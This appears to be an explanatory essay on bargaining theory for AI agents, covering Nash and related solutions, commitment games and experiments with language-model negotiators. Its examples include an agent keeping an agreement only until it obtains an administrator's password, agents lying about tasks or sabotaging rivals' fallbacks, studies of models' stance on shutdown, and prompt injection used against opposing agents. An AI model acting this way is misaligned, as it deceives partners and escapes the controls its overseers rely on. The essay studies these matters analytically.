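# Bargaining and Voting Among AI Agents with Fixed Goals

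## Fixed goals, joint decisions and what it means to reject an arrangement

The study of bargaining and voting among AI agents concerns how several agents, each with its own objective, reach one decision for all of them. An AI agent here is a software system that chooses actions to pursue an objective, such as a program that schedules jobs on a factory floor or a language model that negotiates for a client. The theory comes mostly from economics, and much of the evidence comes from politics, where groups with incompatible aims have often had to share institutions.

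Agreement is hard to reach in a group whose members have fixed goals, meaning objectives that argument, pressure or experience does not change. People in a dispute can sometimes persuade one another, and partners who start out as rivals may come to care about the partnership. Agents with fixed goals cannot settle a dispute by changing what they want, but they can still learn. An agent that has overestimated what it would get by walking away may take a deal once someone shows it the correct figure.

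### Two agents and a computing cluster

Suppose two agents, Forecast and Prover, share a computing cluster that supplies 100 machine-hours a night. Forecast runs weather models, Prover searches for mathematical proofs, and each wants as many hours as it can get.

A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much an agent values it, and the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. When chance is involved, the agent compares expected utilities, which are averages weighted by probability. In the simplest version, Forecast's utility is the number of hours it receives, so a night with 60 hours scores 60 and a fair coin toss for the whole cluster scores 50. An agent can have a utility function only if it can compare any two outcomes (completeness) and never prefers x to y, y to z and z to x (transitivity). The numbers have no natural zero or unit. Doubling all of Prover's utilities,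 or adding ten to each, changes none of its choices, so we cannot tell from the numbers alone which of the two agents cares more about an hour.

An agent's fallback is what it gets if there is no agreement. Say that without a schedule both agents submit jobs whenever they like, the jobs collide, and each ends the night with 30 useful hours while 40 go to waste. A mutual gain is an outcome that every member prefers to its fallback. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no alternative would improve it for one member without making another worse off. The two properties come apart:

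| Forecast | Prover | Mutual gain? | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | No, this is the fallback | No |
| 40 | 40 | Yes | No, 20 hours stand idle |
| 50 | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| 65 | 35 | Yes | Yes |
| 80 | 20 | No, Prover would rather walk away | Yes |

Both agents prefer other outcomes to the one in the first row. They disagree about which full-use split to choose among those that give each of them more than 30 hours, because every extra hour for one is an hour less for the other. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one feasible outcome, given the agents' utilities and fallbacks. If the fallbacks are too good, no feasible deal benefits both agents, and the rule has nothing to pick. For example, if each agent could get 60 hours from rented machines, a deal would have to provide more than 120 hours in total to benefit both, but the cluster has only 100. Talks would then fail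 even though neither agent had made a mistake.

### Fixed goals and fixed demands

An agent with a fixed goal can still compromise a great deal. For example, an agent that only ever wants as many paperclips as possible might dispute 100 tonnes of steel with an agent that only wants bridges. If a fight would leave the paperclip agent with 20 tonnes, it accepts an even split, because it can make more paperclips from 50 tonnes. It gives up fighting, but its goal hasn't changed, and it would still melt down the bridges if it could do so without losing anything.

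A fixed demand is a particular outcome or share that an agent insists on, whatever the consequences. An agent that demands all the steel turns down 50 tonnes, then 90, then 99, and if the other side holds firm, it ends up with the 20 tonnes it gets from the fight. It can make fewer paperclips with those 20 tonnes than with any of the offers it rejected.

An agent may have a fixed demand because it bound itself to one, hoping that the other side would see this and give way, or because its designer wrote the demand in as a rule. An all-or-nothing goal is similar, but an agent with such a goal may accept compromises that an agent with a fixed demand would refuse. If a simulation needs 80 machines at once and produces nothing on 79, its owner has no reason to accept 79. But the owner would agree to alternate nights with a rival, or to toss a coin for the whole cluster, since half a chance of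 a result is better than none.

The other side will find these cases hard to tell apart because it sees only a refusal, and an agent with an ordinary fixed goal has a strong incentive to pretend that it cannot go below its opening bid.

### Consent, majorities and legitimacy

In bargaining, every member is a veto player, meaning that the status quo cannot change without its consent. As a result, no member that understands the offer ends up worse off than it would be under its fallback, but a single holdout can block a plan that all the others want.

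Voting removes each agent's veto. For example, a third agent, Archive, which makes backup copies of files, might join the cluster, with the fallback now 20 hours each. Under majority rule, Forecast and Prover could then vote themselves 50 hours each and leave Archive with none. This result is Pareto-optimal, but it leaves Archive 20 hours worse off than no agreement would. A vote can settle matters that bargaining would leave in deadlock, partly because it can impose a loss on a member. That raises the question of why Archive should accept the result.

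People obey joint decisions partly because of legitimacy. An arrangement is legitimate in this sense when its members think they ought to obey its decisions even when they lose. A voter whose party has lost an election keeps paying taxes, only partly from fear of the tax office. Many losers also think the winners have won the right to decide. A legitimate government can therefore impose losses without watching everyone all the time.

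An agent acts on legitimacy only if its utility function gives weight to legitimacy. If Archive's goal counts only backed-up files, the fairness of the vote gives it no reason to comply, and the result is useful only for predicting what Forecast and Prover will do. If those two regard the vote as binding and lock out anyone who breaks it, Archive has a good reason to comply, but only because of the lockout. A designer could also build an agent whose goal gives weight to having lost a fair vote, and legitimacy would then affect that agent's choices much as it affects people's. Intelligence alone does not guarantee that an agent's goal includes this.

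### Three ways of rejecting an arrangement

A rejecter is a member that denies the arrangement's legitimacy, even if it complies for now. Rejecters differ in what, if anything, would keep them in the arrangement.

Some agents have a fallback that no feasible deal can beat. Suppose Archive owns machines that give it 120 hours a night, and it must switch them off to join. The cluster supplies 100 hours in total, so Archive would be worse off joining even if it received all of them. Archive has no objection to the others or to cooperation, and it could change its answer if the cluster were bigger or if it could keep its own machines running.

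Other agents gain when no agreement is reached. Suppose an agent's only goal is to cut a building's electricity use, and the operators will turn the cluster off if the members cannot agree. This agent does best if the talks fail. Any agreement that gives the others more hours on the cluster is worse for it, because those hours use power it wanted to save. The others can win its agreement only by offering to save electricity some other way, perhaps by shutting down a larger cluster elsewhere in the building.

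Some agents comply with an arrangement only while doing so serves their goals. Prover may keep to an even split for as long as Forecast could lock it out for cheating, then take all 100 hours on the night it acquires the administrator's password. Until that night, it behaves just as a loyal member would. This follows from having a fixed goal that gives no weight to the arrangement. Such an agent can still be a reliable partner in a self-enforcing agreement, one that each member keeps because keeping it serves that member's goal better than breaking it. But the agreement can fail if the consequences of breaking it change.

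An agent that benefits from a failure to agree may also have reason to pretend that it is rejecting offers only because it has a very good alternative. The others will then spend their time drafting better offers, which it will also reject.

### How far today's systems fit the assumption

Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* sets out a theoretical reason to expect advanced AI to behave as if it had a utility function. According to this argument, an agent that does not maximise expected utility will accept some series of trades that leaves it with a guaranteed loss. If Prover preferred Monday's slot to Tuesday's, Tuesday's to Wednesday's and Wednesday's to Monday's, a rival could charge it a small fee for each swap and repeat the cycle until Prover had nothing left. Whether existing systems are coherent in this way is an empirical question.

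Much of the recent work starts from *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a coffee mug or stopping an attempt to shut the model down. They had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes, swapping the order of the options to cancel out any habit of picking the first. They then fitted a utility to each outcome and checked how well the utilities accounted for the choices. Models that scored higher on a general-knowledge test had a better fit and fewer circular preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, and answers to open-ended questions matched the model's own highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

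Two further results from the same work bear on whether such goals are fixed. When Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preferences had flipped, larger models tended to give lower ratings to futures with bigger flips, though this is not evidence that they would resist a change. A developer can still change a model's preferences by retraining it, even if it resists argument. After fine-tuning, a small Llama model matched the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly 79.6% of the time, up from 41.7%.

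The models in that study only stated their preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 newer models start on the task they picked, and partly confirmed the trend. When choosing between questions to answer, more capable models had fewer circular preferences (a correlation of −0.67). The trend was weaker for choices between occupational tasks. Excluding models that strongly favoured one position on the page shrank that correlation to −0.25, which chance could easily produce.

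Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, are more sceptical. They took outcomes from the 2025 list, wrote seven versions of each, graded from least to most attractive, and compared every version with the same 30 other statements. A coherent chooser should never pick a statement less often after it has improved. On average, the models met this standard in 59.5% of the sequences, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, did so in 80.1%. The models could usually tell which version was better, since they chose it about 97% of the time when shown two versions side by side. The mid-sized GPT-5.4 model did better than the full one. Reasoning helped in that family, raising the full model's score from 41.3% to 58.6%.

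The test is strict, since a single small dip anywhere in seven steps counts as failure, and most of the curves did rise overall. Together, the two lines of work suggest that current models probably have a rough ranking with local contradictions. That may be good enough for predicting a model's opinions, but a bargaining solution is calculated from the utilities themselves, so the contradictions could change who gets what.

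A ranking also doesn't have to drive behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found coherent preferences in seven models and then tried to use them as incentives. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its essay, translation or other text won a competition. The outcome was sometimes one the model had ranked high and sometimes one it had ranked low. Blind judges preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Simply urging the models to try hard produced the winning text in 76.8% of comparisons. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related result in economic games. Preferences fitted to a model's answers mispredicted the outcomes of its play, most consistently the amount of money it kept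 for itself.

Models also give way in discussion. In *Moral Choice and Collective Reasoning*, a student course project by Amangeldi, DellaMaria and colleagues, pairs of models debated which of two AI models to save from shutdown. Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.3 changed sides in 25–40% of their debates, depending on length, and Grok 4.1 in 0–2.5%. The prompt told every model that the aim was to reach consensus, which must have encouraged yielding but doesn't by itself explain why the rates differed. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that language models moved more strongly towards their peers' answers in group discussion than people did.

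An agent may yield in words without giving up its position. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activations of four models facing a unanimous majority and found that agents that had yielded still represented the premise they began with. The parallel is loose because the study concerned a premise rather than a goal, but it is a reason not to assume that an agent that concedes has changed its goal.

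Today's systems fit the assumption of fixed goals poorly, some much worse than others. Most experiments on bargaining and voting among language models work around this by writing the goal into the prompt, so they test how a model acts when told to pursue a goal, for as long as it follows that instruction.

### When the concepts behind a goal change

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has a different doubt, which better coherence would not remove. In *Coalitional agency* he grants that agents have good reason to protect their goals, because an agent that has changed its goal will not want the old one back. But an agent can keep a goal unchanged only if it keeps thinking in the same concepts, and learning changes concepts. His example is a medieval believer whose highest aim is that his soul should reach heaven. The believer grows wiser and concludes that souls and heaven do not exist. He could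 drop the aim, or adapt it into something like avoiding torture while alive. If the aim were totally fixed, he would have to base his decisions on increasingly contorted suppositions about a world in which God did exist.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) formalized this problem before Ngo's essay. A utility function defined over the states of one model of the world may have no definite value over the states of the model that replaces it, and the agent cannot plan until it resolves this. De Blanc proposes building a map φ from new states to old ones, using what the agent knows about the effects of its actions in each model. The agent then scores a new state x by U(φ(x)), the original utility of the corresponding old state.

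The best reply to Ngo is similar, though its author did not write it with him in mind. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* describes a hypothetical species that values warmth for its own sake and then discovers that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The species could despair that heat does not exist, or it could conclude that heat was moving particles all along and value them accordingly. Arbital recommends the second response as the default, so that when X turns out to consist of Y, Y inherits X's place in the utility function. *Natural Latents* (2025) adds mathematical support by giving conditions under which one agent's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's, even if the match is only approximate.

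This answers Ngo in the case of heat, but it is a much weaker answer in the case of souls. Particle motion does everything people had thought heat did, while the believer in souls has found nothing that does what a soul was supposed to do. Arbital also concedes that an agent that stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent as one that carried the value over, so consistency alone gives no reason to prefer either. A designer could specify the translation rule along with the goal, but there would still need to be something to translate the goal into.

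How much this matters depends on what the goal is about. Almost nothing an agent might learn during a negotiation would change what it means by "machine-hours" or "tonnes of steel". It is more likely to revise its concept of "harm" or "the nation", which makes goals stated in those terms less stable. Long-lived agreements written in those terms have the same problem, because two members may revise the concept in different directions while each still believes it is keeping the agreement.

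## Two agents divide a resource

Forecast and Prover each have a fallback of 30 hours, but they still have to choose among the splits of the 100 hours that benefit both. The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), and most later theorists either build on his answer or dispute it.

### Nash's axioms and the product rule

Nash described a bargaining problem with two ingredients: the pairs of utilities that the agents could reach together, and the pair they would get if talks failed. He assumed that the agents could use lotteries, so that any weighted average of two reachable pairs is reachable too. He then set aside the question of how the talks would go and listed four conditions (axioms) that a reasonable answer should meet:

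- Pareto-optimality: the rule always picks a Pareto-optimal outcome.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both agents gain the same.
- Independence of scale: changing the unit or the zero point of an agent's utilities does not change which outcome the rule picks.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some outcomes that the rule did not pick become unavailable, it still picks the same one.

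Exactly one rule satisfies all four. It picks the deal with the largest product of gains, (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the agents' utilities under the deal and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities under their fallbacks. For the cluster, a 50/50 split gives 20 × 20 = 400, while a 65/35 split gives 35 × 5 = 175.

A slightly more detailed version of the cluster example shows why the agents' gains are multiplied. Suppose Forecast completes one regional forecast an hour, Prover completes three lemmas (small steps in a larger proof) an hour, and each agent's utility is the number of items it completes. Prover has only enough problems to fill 54 hours a night.

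If we count Prover's lemmas in batches of three, an extra hour is worth one unit to either agent. By the scale axiom, this doesn't change the solution. Without the 54-hour limit, the agents would be dividing 40 extra hours in a symmetrical problem, so symmetry and Pareto-optimality would give them 20 each. The limit rules out only the deals in which Prover gets more than 24 extra hours, so by the last axiom the 20/20 deal is still the solution with the limit in place.

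The general proof works the same way. It rescales the utilities so that the product-maximising deal gives each agent a gain of exactly 1. No feasible deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery that gave such a deal a small probability would have a higher product. The feasible deals therefore all lie within a symmetrical triangle, and removing deals that the agents didn't choose from that triangle doesn't change the outcome.

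### Three rules, three divisions

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky (1975) objected to the last axiom. The most Prover could gain falls from 40 extra hours to 24 once the limit applies, but Nash's rule gives it 20 either way. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, each agent gets the same fraction of its best possible gain, meaning the most it could gain from a deal that leaves the other no worse off than its fallback. Forecast's best possible gain is 40 extra hours and Prover's is 24. Each receives 62.5% of that, so Forecast gets 25 extra hours and Prover gets 15, which uses up the 40.

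The equal-gains rule, also called the egalitarian rule, gives both agents the same increase in utility. Prover needs 10 extra hours to complete 30 more lemmas, while Forecast needs 30 to complete 30 more forecasts.

| Rule | Hours (Forecast / Prover) | Extra forecasts / extra lemmas | Hours if Forecast's fallback rises to 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 / 50 | 20 / 60 | 58 / 42 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 55 / 45 | 25 / 45 | 58 / 42 |
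| Equal gains | 60 / 40 | 30 / 30 | 64 / 36 |

All three divisions are Pareto-optimal, and both agents prefer any of them to no deal. Forecast does best under the equal-gains division and Prover under the Nash division, and these two differ by ten hours a night.

Each rule has a drawback. The equal-gains rule depends on the units used to measure utility. If Prover's designer had given one point for every three lemmas, the rule would have split the hours 50/50. A designer who knew that the other side would apply this rule could get the agent more hours by scaling down its utilities.

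The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule makes an agent's share depend on its best possible outcome, even though nobody expects that outcome. Prover would gain five hours a night if Forecast believed its false claim to have an unlimited supply of problems, but in this example the same lie would gain it nothing under Nash's rule.

Nash's rule can leave an agent worse off when its options improve. Suppose two agents can choose among plans with gains of (0, 100), (75, 75) and (100, 0), or any lottery over them. Nash's rule gives each agent 75. Then an upgrade to the system adds a plan worth 100 to the first agent and 70 to the second. Whatever the first agent gets, the second can now get at least as much as before. But the new plan has the highest product of gains, so Nash's rule selects it, and the second agent gets 70 instead of 75. If the second agent foresaw this, it would have a reason to block the upgrade.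 After the same upgrade, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would give each agent about 77.

Under all three rules, an agent gets a bigger share if its fallback improves. The last column of the table shows what happens if Forecast finds a way to get 46 hours without a deal. The first two rules then give the same split because only 24 hours are left to divide and Prover could use all of them, so its limit no longer matters. When every hour counts equally, Nash's rule gives Forecast (100 + a − b) / 2 hours, where a is Forecast's fallback and b is Prover's. Forecast therefore gains half an hour in the deal for each hour it adds to its own fallback or takes off Prover's.

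This creates bad incentives. Forecast may pay to keep rented machines available even though it never intends to use them. It could also write a script that floods the queue with junk jobs if talks fail. If the script would cut Prover's fallback from 30 hours to 10 and leave Forecast's unchanged, Forecast would get 60 hours instead of 50, provided Prover believed the script would run.

### Goods that cannot be split

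Suppose both agents want a specialised machine that only one of them can have, and neither gets it without a deal. The machine is worth 90 credits to Prover and 60 to Forecast. Tossing a fair coin for it would give them expected gains of 45 and 30. Both would do better if Prover took the machine and paid Forecast 40 credits, leaving gains of 50 and 40. Nash's rule would set the payment at 45, so that each gained 45.

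Payment does better than the lottery because the machine always goes to the agent that can do more with it. But both agents must value the currency. If Prover has no budget, or if Forecast values only forecasts and can't buy any with credits, they have to use the lottery. A lottery requires only that the agents care about expected utility, that neither can rig the draw, and that the loser gives up the machine after the draw, when it no longer has any chance of winning.

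In the early 1990s, computer scientists designing rules for negotiating machines found that lotteries could also discourage lying. In one of their examples, two delivery agents start at the same post office, each with a sack of letters, and can swap letters before they set out. Without a deal, each agent delivers its own sack, so its gain from a deal is the distance it saves. The agents follow a protocol that maximises the product of their gains.

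Suppose delivering either sack takes 8 units of travel, and one 8-unit trip round a loop would cover both. Honest agents toss a coin for the trip, so each expects to travel 4 units. But suppose the first agent hides a letter for a nearby address, which would take 2 units to deliver separately. Its declared letters would take only 6 units to deliver alone. If a deal has to be a definite division of the letters, the first agent seems to have no reason to accept an 8-unit trip, so the second agent delivers all the declared letters. The first agent then travels 2 units to deliver its hidden letter, half of what it would have expected to travel if it had been honest.

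The designers changed the rules so that a weighted coin decided who delivered all the declared letters. If the first agent makes the trip with probability p, its apparent gain is 6 − 8p and the second agent's gain is 8p. The product of these gains is highest at p = 3/8. The first agent, which lied, now expects to travel 3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25 units, slightly more than the 4 it would have travelled by telling the truth.

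Lotteries do not remove every incentive to lie, because an agent can also declare a letter that does not exist. The agent risks exposure if the coin sends the other agent to deliver that letter, and a large enough penalty would deter the lie. But an agent that can write a fake letter on the spot avoids that risk, and on some street maps it benefits from the lie. The designers proved that under this kind of lottery, no lie about tasks benefits an agent if an extra task never adds more work to a list than to a shorter list contained in it. Sending faxes meets that condition if the only work is connecting to each destination, but delivering letters does not meet it on every street map.

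These results show that the right rules can sometimes lead agents with fixed, selfish goals to be honest. They assume that the agents have accepted the rules, including the one that maximises the product.

### Why known utilities do not settle the division

If two perfectly rational agents don't lie and know each other's utilities and fallbacks exactly, it might seem that they would work out how to divide the resource and agree at once.

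Suppose each agent writes down the number of hours it wants. If the two numbers add up to 100 or less, each agent gets what it wrote, and otherwise both get their 30-hour fallback. If Prover writes 35, Forecast's best reply is 65, and Prover's best reply to 65 is 35. The same is true of 50 and 50, or 40 and 60. Every full split that gives each agent at least 30 hours is an equilibrium, meaning neither agent can do better by changing only its own number. An agent can work out its best number from the utilities and a belief about the other's number, but the utilities don't determine that belief.

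Specifying how the agents negotiate can narrow down the split. In economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, the agents take turns making offers, and the gains shrink with every rejection. If the 40 extra hours shrink by 10% each time, an agent will accept 90% of the proposer's share, because rejecting the offer would make it the proposer in the next round. The proposer's share x is therefore 40 − 0.9x, which gives the proposer about 21.1 hours and the other agent 18.9. The other agent accepts this offer immediately. As the loss from each rejection falls towards zero, the split approaches Nash's 20/20.

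This is the strongest argument that rational agents can divide the resource by themselves, and it works if someone has already fixed the procedure. The shares depend on who makes the first offer and how much each agent loses from delay. If Forecast can refuse to take turns or insist on going first, the agents need to bargain over the procedure before they can use it.

Appealing to fairness doesn't settle which rule to use either. People might accept a smaller share because they find one of Nash's axioms convincing. But an agent whose only goal is to produce lemmas judges a rule by how many lemmas it yields, so Prover argues for Nash's rule and Forecast argues for equal gains. They could compromise on the 55/45 division, which lies between the two, but they could disagree about that rule too.

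### Agents trained on different ideas of fairness

Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, tested what happens when agents disagree about what is fair. They had in mind two companies that separately train negotiating systems, each with a defensible idea of fairness, and then deploy them against each other. The study predates today's language-model agents and used small reinforcement learners, which improve by trial and error.

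In the simplest bargaining game in the study, two players repeatedly choose B or S. Both get nothing if their choices differ, and they disagree about which match is better. For example, matching on B might give one player 4 and the other 1, while matching on S gives each player 2. A player that wants the highest total can then defend B (5 against 4), and one that wants to protect the worse-off player can defend S (2 against 1). A player that follows Nash, maximizing the product of the payoffs, can defend tossing a shared coin to choose between B and S. The coin toss gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, whose product is 4.5, compared with 4 for either option alone.

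Stastny and colleagues used two learning methods. In the first, an agent accounts for how its behaviour will affect what the other agent learns. In the second, an agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen measure of welfare, and a punishment policy that it switches to when it detects cheating. They tested the second method with two welfare measures, the sum of the payoffs and the same sum minus a penalty for inequality.

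The first experiments used games with only one sensible way to cooperate, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, a player scores 1 for picking up any coin and loses 2 whenever a coin of its own colour is taken by the other player. Agents from separate training runs typically cooperated in these games. In the bargaining games, even separately trained agents that shared a welfare measure did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different measures did much worse.

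The scoring compared each result with failure to cooperate and with the best achievable result, using whichever welfare measure gave it the highest score. It therefore penalized agents only for failing to coordinate, not for which kind of fairness they preferred. The agents also had full knowledge of each other's rewards, so the failures did not come from bluffing or from misunderstanding what the other side wanted.

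The agents failed differently in the two bargaining games. In the game with B and S, they kept choosing different options, and neither treated the mismatch as cheating. In the second game, players collected coins on a grid. They had to step on some coins together, while others were for one player alone. Taking all the joint coins produced the highest total but benefited one player more, so an agent whose goal penalised inequality favoured sometimes giving the other player a solo coin. An agent that maximised the total classified some of these solo-coin moves as cheating and punished them.

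The evidence is weaker for the agents that learned to anticipate each other. On the grid, nearly all of them settled on egalitarian play. The researchers labelled the slightly less egalitarian ones "utilitarian" for the comparison, and unsurprisingly found little extra failure between the two groups. They also discarded runs in which an agent trained to maximise the total had learned the egalitarian outcome in the B and S game. That makes sense for a test of clashing rules, but the results therefore don't show how often such clashes would arise.

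A more flexible agent did better. It had a set of acceptable welfare measures and picked another from the set whenever its partner seemed to be following a different one. It punished its partner only if no measure in the set could explain the partner's behaviour. In the simple game, coordination then failed only when the two agents' sets had no measure in common.

However, a stubborn partner benefits, because an agent that will accept either the highest total or the more equal outcome ends up with the equal outcome whenever its partner accepts nothing else. Stastny and colleagues prove a limit that does not depend on this algorithm. Suppose that each fairness rule is an equilibrium when both agents follow it, and that a mismatch between the rules is wasteful. Then an agent in a mismatch gets no more than it would under whichever rule is worse for it. If it could get more, it would have a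 reason to abandon one of those equilibria. With the payoffs above, the first player gets at most 2 in a mismatch and the second at most 1. Any policy that does better than this against a range of partners must be exploitable by some partner.

So flexibility has a drawback, and a designer who expects stubborn opponents might reasonably leave it out. If both designers do that, their agents get nothing. The researchers suggested training agents to discuss which fairness principle to use. Language models can now have that discussion, but the main experiments with them have varied the agents' manner, instructions and strength, and have not tested agents with different fairness rules against each other.

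### Language models with fixed instructions

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and negotiated with every other agent in three scenarios: the sale of a chair, a rental agreement and a job offer. This produced about 120,000 negotiations. The agents could not revise their instructions between matches, and the organisers told the agents that they could walk away.

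In the chair sale, every extra dollar for the seller was a dollar less for the buyer. The rental and the job offer involved several issues, so the agents could trade a concession on one for a concession on another. A landlord who wants a long lease and a tenant who wants low rent can both gain that way. The researchers used another model to score each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and attention to the other side's needs. They also measured how dominant each set of instructions was.

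Warm agents reached deals significantly more often in both kinds of scenario. In the negotiations with several issues, they also earned more points overall because they avoided breakdowns. Among the negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned less and dominant agents claimed more.

In the cluster example, an agent can lose hours on average by demanding too much. Forecast gains 35 hours over its fallback from a 65/35 split and 20 from an even one. If it demands 65, it must therefore close at least 57% as many deals as it would by demanding 50 to gain as many hours on average. An agent with a fixed goal would lower its demand if negotiations broke down too often, but an agent instructed to make a fixed demand would keep making it.

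The competition did not assign warmth at random, so the people who wrote friendly instructions may also have written better ones in other respects. The researchers deliberately limited their statistical model to two predictors, warmth and dominance. It is also unclear how much of the pattern carries over to stronger models. Vaccaro and colleagues found that some effective tactics had no real human counterpart. One was prompt injection, in which an agent slips text into the conversation that the other side's model may treat as a new instruction. An agent whose goal exists only in its prompt is seriously vulnerable to this, since an opponent can try to replace the goal instead of bargaining.

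Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real goods and varied the model the agents used. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told its Claude model what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. Each had a budget of $100. The agents then traded on a Slack channel without checking back with anyone. In the run whose deals were honored, all the agents used Claude Opus 4.5 and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met and handed over the goods.

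Anthropic also ran three copies of the market. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The same person completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the owner and $38 when Haiku did.

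A bargaining solution calculated from what the buyer and the seller want would give the same price in both cases. The difference came from the agents' skill, which none of the three rules takes into account. The price estimates may overstate this a little because, as Anthropic acknowledges, Opus may also have been better at finding good opportunities.

Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also started by asking for about $26 more. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference shrank to around $1, which could easily be chance. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. These results don't show that instructions are irrelevant. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but people chose their own instructions, and 69 people is a small sample for detecting a modest effect. Anthropic notes that its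 result conflicts with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that the way people prompt their agents does affect results.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) compares the effects of models and instructions more fairly. Employees in six offices each offered a book and sent an agent to trade it for one they would like better. The researchers re-ran every trading floor dozens of times, changing both the models and the instructions. The model again affected the negotiating results more than the instructions did. This is consistent with the earlier competition, where every agent ran on the same model, so differences in negotiating skill came mainly from the instructions.

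Even a perfect rule for dividing gains produces a poor division if it starts from the wrong utilities. The agents in Project Swap had only a five-minute chat to learn a person's taste. An agent's ranking of ten books then matched the person's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. According to Anthropic, the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented, and much less because of how they traded. In the earlier project, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

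The people in Project Deal did not notice who had the stronger agent. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. People can evidently regard a division as fair without knowing that a better agent would have got them more, so a legitimate arrangement may still be systematically worse for some of its members.

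These were easy conditions for reaching agreement. Most possible trades benefited both sides, and a seller who found no buyer kept the snowboard. In a market with dozens of traders, an agent that fails with one partner can try another, while Forecast and Prover have only each other. Anthropic did not set up its market to be especially adversarial, and each deal ended when the goods changed hands, so no agent had to keep a promise over months. These results don't show what agents do when a breakdown would be ruinous, when one agent can make the other's fallback worse, or when one would rather see the talks fail.

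### When one agent rejects the division

Even if Forecast denies that Nash's rule has any authority over it, it may still take the 50 hours, because 50 is better than 30. Two agents can agree to a one-off division that benefits them both without thinking it legitimate or accepting each other's ideas of fairness.

A division that the agents have to renew every night is more fragile. In the simple cluster, where each agent always wants more hours, suppose that either can break the schedule and take all 100 hours for one night. The other then stops cooperating for good, and each gets 30 hours every night after that. Let δ be the weight an agent gives to each night relative to the one before it. The weight is below 1 if the agent prefers early results or if the cluster might close. An agent with a nightly share of s hours gets a weighted total of s / (1 − δ) hours by keeping to the schedule and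 100 + 30δ / (1 − δ) by breaking it, so it keeps to the schedule only if δ is at least (100 − s) / 70.

That threshold is about 0.71 for an agent with a share of 50 hours, 0.86 with 40 hours, and 0.93 with 35. The agent with the smaller share is the first to find cheating worthwhile, so an even split survives more impatience than an uneven one. Even an agent that is indifferent to fairness therefore has a practical reason to avoid leaving its partner too small a share. The arrangement also depends entirely on the punishment, and once Prover has the administrator's password, no value of δ keeps it to the schedule.

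Rejecting a rule can also be a negotiating tactic. Forecast might call Nash's rule unfair and insist on equal gains because, in the version with lemmas and forecasts, that would raise its share from 50 hours to 60. Prover can't tell whether Forecast means it. If Forecast has only a fixed goal, it will accept 50 once it is convinced it can't get 60, so Prover has good reason to ignore the complaint. For the tactic to work, Forecast needs a binding commitment that proves it would walk away from 50.

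## Both sides lock in their demands before talks

A commitment is a binding restriction that an agent places on its own later choices and can prove to others. If Forecast could commit to walking away from any deal that gives it less than 60 hours, Prover would have to choose between 40 hours and its fallback of 30, and it would take the 40. But Prover can make commitments too, and the two agents' commitments may be incompatible.

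### The demand game

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), by Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems, describes a simple case. Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, want the same resource. Alice has bound herself to accept no less than 50%, and Bob has bound himself to accept no less than 70%. The demands add up to 120% and neither agent can lower theirs, so they reach no deal and each gets their fallback.

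Suppose the resource is 100 units of computing time and the fallback is a fight. The fight destroys 60 units and gives each side an equal chance of winning the remaining 40, so each expects 20. Both agents would have preferred to get 50 each, and Alice would have preferred even the 30 units that Bob's demand left her.

An agent with an ordinary fixed goal might still lock in a demand like this, because committing helps if the other side learns of the commitment in time. Suppose Alice proves that she can't accept less than 70 units while Bob is still free to choose. Bob will accept the remaining 30 because a fight is worth only 20 to him. Alice could demand anything just under 80 and he would still prefer the deal to a fight.

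The difficulty arises when she doesn't know whether Bob is still free. Suppose she thinks he is free with probability p and has otherwise already committed to 70. If she commits to 70 now, she expects 70p + 20(1 − p). If she looks first, she can accept 30 from a committed Bob and, we assume, split evenly with an uncommitted one, so she expects 50p + 30(1 − p). Committing is better whenever p is above 1/3. At p = 1/2, she expects 45 units from committing and 40 from looking first. If Bob reasons the same way, both commit and get 20 each, when they could have had 50 each by looking first.

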